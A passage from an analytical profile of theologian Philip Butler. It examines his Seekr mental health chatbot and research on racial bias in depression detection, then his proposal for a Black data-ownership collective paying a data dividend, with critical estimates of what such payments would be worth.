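| White users' language | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users' language | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a model accounts for. The model trained on White users accounted for about 15% of the variation among White users and under 2% among Black users, which is too little in either group to diagnose anyone.

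The bottom row is surprising because the model trained on Black users did not work for Black users, as it should have if their absence from the data were the only problem. The study supports Butler's suspicion of tools built around white people, but it also suggests that adding Black language to the training data may not be enough.

Sunny Rai said in the Chicago Crusader article *Language of Depression Among Black Americans is Not the Same* that depression may not show in Black participants' social media language. Her colleague Sharath Chandra Guntuku was more cautious, and mentioned differences in how people use social media and how much they disclose on it.

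In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argued for that second explanation. Facebook is public, and someone who faces both racism and the stigma of mental illness has good reason to keep quiet there. He thought people might say more to a chatbot, because it seems less judgemental, and that newer models might interpret their language more accurately. He also noted that Black Americans differ greatly from one another, which is a problem for any chatbot with a single Black voice, including Seekr.

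A later study fits his argument. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, used transcripts of clinical interviews instead of public posts. An older type of model, before any correction for bias, caught 46% of the depressed African American participants and 71% of the depressed White ones. GPT-4o-mini did much better. With one example to learn from, its balanced accuracy was 0.84 for African Americans and 0.66 for White participants. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on depressed and non-depressed people, so guessing scores 0.5.)

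Only nine African American participants in the data had depression, so one person changes the detection rate by 11 percentage points. A gap between the races also remained on this measure, though it now ran in the opposite direction. The result therefore doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem, but it does make it hard to believe that depression leaves no trace in Black people's language.

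None of this shows that Seekr works. The 2022 version was meant to ask questions, and a script can do that well without estimating how depressed a user is.

### Does it help, and is it safe?

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of Seekr. Butler told Griese that IFS is "highly effective" and that its training has a waiting list of a year or two. The waiting list shows that therapists want to learn the method, not that clients get better. Researchers have run few randomised trials of IFS, and the best known, from 2013, enrolled people with rheumatoid arthritis. That trial also used human therapists, who can notice when a client goes silent or starts to cry.

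The evidence for CBT is far stronger, and some of it involves chatbots. *An Integrative Survey on Mental Health Conversational Agents* (2023) cites a randomised trial of Woebot, a CBT bot for young adults that relied heavily on prewritten dialogue. The trial is encouraging for Seekr's format, though CBT is only Seekr's secondary method.

*AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, a recent feasibility study, examined a tool that helps people reconsider upsetting thoughts. Its 61 participants, 17 of them Black, used the tool an average of about seven times each and reported small-to-moderate changes in many symptoms. Because of its design, the study is better evidence that people will use such a tool than that the tool reduced their symptoms.

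A dialogue tree has a clear safety advantage because it can only produce lines its writers put there. Jeffrey Cho, who worked on a survey of mental health chatbots with Guntuku, told the Chicago Crusader that medical researchers avoid generative methods to keep control of the dialogue. But a script can miss something important in what a user says. People in trouble are often vague, and De Freitas and his colleagues had found that many apps respond better to explicit statements about self-harm than to vague ones.

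Privacy is another difficulty. The store page presents Seekr as a discreet place for people who do not want therapy, are not ready for it or are between sessions. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry before her death. Her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal, and months passed before her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on her laptop. ChatGPT is a very different product from Seekr, and one case cannot establish that a chatbot caused a death. But the secrecy that makes it easier to confide in a chatbot can also prevent other people from learning that the user needs help.

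A basic independent evaluation of Seekr would not take long. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, published in 2025, rated four popular therapy bots in under 40 minutes each. All four scored zero on training data because their makers had not disclosed any.

Testing Butler's main idea would take a proper trial. Researchers could give some Black users Seekr and others a version that asks the same questions in a neutral voice, then see who kept using it and who felt better. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (2025) has already compared ChatBlackGPT with ChatGPT, so researchers take the general question seriously. The answer would also matter to other developers, such as the psychologist Kamilah Woodson. The Dig, Howard University's news site, describes her similar app for students, which combines AI with narrative therapy and culturally responsive care.

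### Introspect

The Iliff AI Institute also lists Introspect, an open-source conversational agent for mental health support. The institute does not call it Seekr's successor, and their designs differ considerably.

Introspect uses retrieval-augmented generation. When someone writes a message, the software searches a collection of therapeutic literature for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write its reply. This should reduce invented advice but cannot eliminate it, since a model can apply a sound passage to the wrong person.

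The agent also switches between open-ended, reflective and resource-oriented conversation, depending on what the user brings up. The resource-oriented mode departs from the 2022 Seekr, which left people to come up with their own answers. Because the code is open, outsiders can inspect how Introspect makes these choices, which they could not easily do with a commercial bot.

Introspect also detects crises and escalates them automatically. The research on race and language matters most here, because the software has to judge from someone's words whether they are in danger. It could miss the way a Black user expresses despair and fail to send for help, or it may mistake ordinary speech for rage and raise a false alarm. The institute does not say who receives the alarm. A call to a counsellor would be a nuisance at worst, but a visit from the police could put a Black user in more danger than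 the crisis did.

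## Data ownership, the AI Institute and his views on AI, 2020 to 2026

Iliff launched the AI Institute in early 2019 with a grant from the Henry Luce Foundation, about a year before Butler came to the school. Iliff School of Theology's *Dr. Michael P. Hemenway* names Michael Hemenway as a co-founder, and a 2021 conference biography, NISO Plus' *Michael Hemenway*, still lists him as its director. Butler soon spoke for the institute, giving a plenary lecture on AI for Black mental health at the 2020 Renewal Conference, according to Iliff School of Theology's *Renewal Conference 2020*.

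By about 2021 the Iliff AI Institute listed him as a term assistant professor and one of its two "partner directors", with Alires Almon. He later became the only director, though nobody seems to have announced when. The Social Science Research Council lists him as director and assistant professor, so he probably became sole director before his promotion.

The promotion came after spring 2024, when Simon still introduced him as an assistant professor. In December 2025, an Iliff School of Theology staff page still listed both of his older titles, so either the changes were recent or nobody had updated the page.

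Butler is currently an associate professor at Iliff School of Theology and director of the AI Institute, according to the school's *Iliff Faculty*. Woodward also described him as the institute's director in June 2026. The University of Colorado lists him as a visiting fellow, without dates.

### Faces and voices

As partner director, Butler led the 80/20 project on facial recognition. The Henry Luce Foundation explains that facial recognition tools make many more mistakes on darker skin than on white faces, and that police who used them have falsely arrested African Americans. Scholars at Iliff therefore began compiling a database of face images to match the racial makeup of the world's population, which the foundation describes as 80% non-white. Developers could use the database to audit existing systems and improve later ones.

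An auditor needs enough faces from each group, and doesn't need a representative sample of the world to get them. Black Americans are about 0.6% of the world's people, so a representative set of 10,000 faces would include about 60 of them. If a system misidentified three of the 60, its true error rate for Black Americans could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Including dark-skinned people from other countries would help fill the gap, but the auditor would do better to collect extra faces from the people police are wrongly arresting.

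With better facial recognition, police would make fewer false matches, but they could also follow Black people more reliably. Butler's answer seems to be data ownership, which he told Griese in 2022 was one of the 80/20 project's goals. People who owned their pictures might be able to refuse some uses of them. The institute no longer lists the project and does not appear to have released the database.

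Its current list includes Voices from the Culture, a language model that the Iliff AI Institute says it trained on more than 120 years of Black literature. The model has four voices: the turn of the 20th century, the early to mid-20th century, the civil rights era, and the 1980s to the present. Each is meant to reflect the dialects and perspectives of its time.

Ten thousand books contain roughly a billion words, but developers train capable language models on trillions. The institute has therefore probably adapted an existing model, as Latimer's developers did, and the original model's speech patterns would carry over.

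Giving each era one voice is a harder problem. In 1903 W. E. B. Du Bois publicly attacked Booker T. Washington for asking Black Southerners to put economic progress ahead of political rights. A student who asks the oldest voice about voting should hear about that quarrel. If the model averages the two men's views, the student will get an opinion neither held.

Many of the project's books from the two later periods are still in copyright. Butler thinks people should be paid for the data they produce, but the institute does not mention paying the writers or their estates.

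### A master plan for data

Butler makes his fullest case for data ownership in *Thinking of a Master Plan* (2024), an essay in the *Georgetown Law Journal*. He took the title from "Paid in Full", a 1987 song by Eric B. & Rakim about having no money.

Butler distinguishes content from other data. Content is data that people make to share or keep, such as a post or a video. Personal data is any trace someone leaves on a device or platform, including medical and financial records. A photograph from a cookout is content, while the phone's record of where it was taken is data but not content. He blurs this distinction slightly by counting biometrics as content, even though a camera can scan someone's face without that person doing anything.

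Butler uses "data citizenship" in two senses in the essay. The first is the responsibility people take for knowing where their data goes and how others use it. The second, which he credits to a conversation with Hemenway, is the footprint people leave online. Butler considers data citizenship and data ownership inseparable.

His plan is a version of the "data dividend" that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed in 2019. Newsom wanted people to share in the wealth that companies make from personal data, much as Alaska pays its residents from oil revenue. In Butler's version, a Black collective, not the government, would track and regulate the trade in its members' pooled data, then pay them a Black universal basic income or provide basic assets such as internet access and utilities. He limits the plan to Black people because his work is for them and because he thinks universal solutions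 tend to leave them out.

Butler writes that the technology for this "does not readily exist at present". He begins with a story set within the next 15 years and works backwards to what it would require. In the story, courts in the United States and the European Union have ruled that a person's data is legally the same as the person's body.

Iman, an artist in Chicago, has to take pills to their mother by three o'clock and an artwork to a museum by five. A train turnstile scans Iman's eyes and opens with the message "Covered by Chicago Black data". Pooled data also funds heated streets that melt snow and gardens that provide fresh food. Iman's mother, Ms. Stone, distrusts all of it and once shot a delivery robot. The usual sentence was seven to ten years, but the collective's lawyer got her ten days of house arrest.

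Iman is running late, so Iman puts on the artwork, a chip that turns emotion into physical powers, and flies invisibly to Ms. Stone's house. At the gallery there turn out to be two Imans. The one who ran the errands was a "data-body", a version of Iman made from data. The original had stayed behind to prepare the exhibit.

Ms. Stone is the most useful character for judging the plan because she refuses most of the technology. Her neighbours respect this and help her, and she can still use the lawyer. But she could not walk down her street without the pavement reading her "bio-signature" or a camera checking her face. Butler imagines this surveillance as protection because the community controls it. A collective that depends on income from data would still have a reason to gather more of it, including from people like her.

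### Following the data

Butler's proposed system has three parts. A blockchain is a list of transactions shared across many computers so that no single company can secretly rewrite it. A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a unique entry on such a list that can record who owns something and who has bought it. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group run partly by software rules, whose members often vote on how to use shared money.

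If a woman's watch recorded a month of her sleep, the collective would register the data as a token and sell access to a mattress company. If the company resold the data to an insurer, the ledger would show the sale and send part of the price to the collective, which would add it to the members' income.

A ledger only shows the sales people register on it, so the mattress company could copy the record to its own server and sell the copy privately. Royalties can also disappear in the open market, as when OpenSea, one of the largest NFT marketplaces, made creators' royalties optional in 2023. Butler would need a law that forces companies to use the ledger, and the government, which he keeps out of the payments, would have to enforce them.

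He also wants people to benefit from their data after a company has removed their names from it. To pay the woman, somebody would have to keep a record connecting her to the anonymous sleep data. A thief or a court could then use that record to find her.

Iliff School of Theology says Butler has built blockchain protocols for a large industrial hemp company, which it does not name. He takes seriously the researcher Inte Gloerich's warning that blockchains can extend colonialism by turning still more of life into something to trade. He replies by asking what would happen if Black people took these colonial technologies and "flipped them on their heads". He doesn't say what would stop the collective's own market from doing what Gloerich describes.

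### What the data would pay

Butler does not estimate the income. The following sum is an illustration and does not come from his essay. Meta used to publish its revenue per Facebook user, and for the United States and Canada this came to about $227 in 2023, the last full year it reported. Suppose a collective persuaded Meta to give up half of it, which would be an astonishing deal:

$$\frac{\$227 \times 0.5}{12} \approx \$9.46 \text{ a month}$$

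The federal poverty line for one person was $15,650 in 2025. A member would need about 138 deals like this one to reach it.

Butler concedes that one person's data is worth very little alone, but says it becomes much more valuable when combined with other people's. He is right, though the Meta figure of $227 already includes that extra value, because Meta earned the money by combining data from billions of people. Pooling could give members more bargaining power, but it would not increase the $227.

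He also cites a data market worth $100.84 billion in 2022. His source covers data and analytics technology, so the total probably includes a lot of revenue from software and services that companies wouldn't owe to the people whose data they use. Even if Americans split all of it equally, each would get about $300 a year.

His figures on the racial wealth gap also need correcting. He writes that the gap between white and Black families rose from $236,500 in 2009 to $983,000 in 2023. The first figure is the difference between medians in a study that followed the same households for 25 years, but the second seems to be the difference between averages, which very rich families pull upwards. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the gap between medians was about $240,000. That is still very large, and a data dividend of $113 a year would barely reduce it.

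A smaller version of the plan is more realistic. In 2022, Butler asked Griese what might happen if people used their data to help pay rent or a utility bill, or if a community pooled its data to pay for a park or a recreation centre. On the same generous terms, 20,000 residents would bring in about $2.3 million a year, which could run a recreation centre but not replace residents' wages.

### Selling a part of yourself

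A serious objection to property rights in data is that owners can sell their property, and the people who need money most will usually sell first. Poor people could end up with the least privacy, and the surveillance would be harder to challenge because they had agreed to it by contract.

Butler replies that he does not want ordinary property, and compares data ownership to the right of publicity, which lets people stop others from using their name, image or likeness commercially without consent. He cites Lisa Raimondi's proposal to combine that right with California's consumer privacy law. The privacy law would help show that an ordinary person's biometric data has commercial value, and the right of publicity would let that person stop a company from using it.

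Licensing is a good start, because it can leave people with more control over their data than selling it outright. But someone who is behind on the rent may sign a bad licence as readily as they would sell. The best protection in Butler's essay is the collective, which could refuse a buyer on behalf of everyone, as a union refuses a bad contract. He treats pooling data as a chance for community organising, but does not explain how the members would decide or what would happen to someone who disagreed.

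Even if a court accepted Butler's comparison of data to part of the body, it would still have to decide which kind of body part data resembles, because Americans may sell their blood plasma but not their kidneys. A market in Black bodies also has a terrible history. Butler knows this, and draws on Chaz Arnett's *Data, the New Cotton* to argue that companies and governments already profit from watching Black communities. His collective would change who gets paid, but whether it would reduce the surveillance depends on what the buyers want.

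### What he thinks about AI

Butler's most consistent view is that Black people must make technology as well as use it. He told Simon in 2024 that otherwise they will always be "the recipient of somebody else's future". Citing Fallon Wilson, he said one obstacle is that many Black people reach the internet through a phone, while most technology is made on a laptop or desktop, and writing code on a phone is much harder. He added that laptops and phones cost about the same, but people can usually pay for a phone in instalments.

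That makes laptops an unusually cheap place to start, although owning one doesn't give anyone control over a large AI model. Someone can write a useful app at home and still depend on a company that raises its prices or withdraws the model the app runs on. Seekr's early script didn't have this problem, but a generative version would.

In 2022 Butler told Griese that AI should treat people with "precision over prediction". He objected to making everybody's life "subject to" a single data set and algorithm. He would rather build a data set for one neighbourhood or group and ask what its people might need. He also considers asking a good question a mark of intelligence, and suggested that a machine could use its data to form a question instead of a forecast.

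A predictive system might give a tenant who has paid late three times a 70% chance of defaulting, and her landlord might then refuse to renew her lease. Software built on Butler's principle might instead ask her what changed in March. She could answer that her employer had moved payday, and she and the landlord could agree on a new due date. Asking her is better for her than the prediction, as long as the landlord doesn't use her answer as another reason to evict her.

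Precision and prediction are less opposed than they are in the slogan, because anyone deciding what to provide for a neighbourhood has to predict what would help, and a small local data set can make that prediction worse. Butler's point about power is stronger. People who are asked a question have a chance to correct the machine, but they often never find out when it has given them a score.

Butler told Simon that most people who push back against AI are afraid of losing the human place as a "dominant kind of apex predator". He compared this with the fear of aliens, which he reads as a fear of being colonised, or of being probed instead of doing the probing. He thinks Black people's hesitation is different, because many of them have already accepted a future that others are making.

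This may explain some of the anxiety, but it cannot show that the anxiety is mistaken. The people Europeans colonised had good reason to fear them. Someone who worries that an AI system will act against its makers' wishes could be attached to human dominance and still be right about the system.

Butler does not seem to have said in public whether he expects AI to cause a catastrophe, how developers should keep it aligned with human intentions, or how governments should regulate it. His Georgetown essay discusses privacy law, but only as it concerns data. In June 2026 he appeared on *Complexified*, a podcast that Religion News Service makes with an institute at Iliff, so his host was also a colleague. The published introduction mentions that earlier episodes had covered "doomsday language", but does not give Butler's opinion of it. It also raises the possibility that AI's deepest promise is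 better questions, which is close to what he told Griese four years earlier.

### *Still Black, Posthuman*

Butler's second monograph, subtitled *A Theory of Uncertainty and Disorder*, is a 208-page book from Orbis Books in the series Ethics and Intersectionality. The bookseller Cokesbury took advance orders with a publication date of 28 October 2026. That date has passed, but there is no clear confirmation that the book is out, and Orbis has listed it as "Coming Soon".

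According to Orbis, Butler combines Black theology, posthumanism, Black literature and physics to study how Black people relate to humanity and to Blackness. He treats Black life as dynamic and unpredictable, and asks how far Western ideas of the human have limited what Black people imagine as liberation. This work continues the argument he made against the word "human" in his first book.

In 2022 Butler gave Griese a hint of what he might mean by disorder. He said researchers usually design experiments with few variables because that makes them easier to control, and he wanted to add many more to bring out a greater range of possible lives. That could make for interesting theology, but it would be a poor way to test an app or a spiritual practice, because researchers limit the variables so that they can tell which one made the difference.
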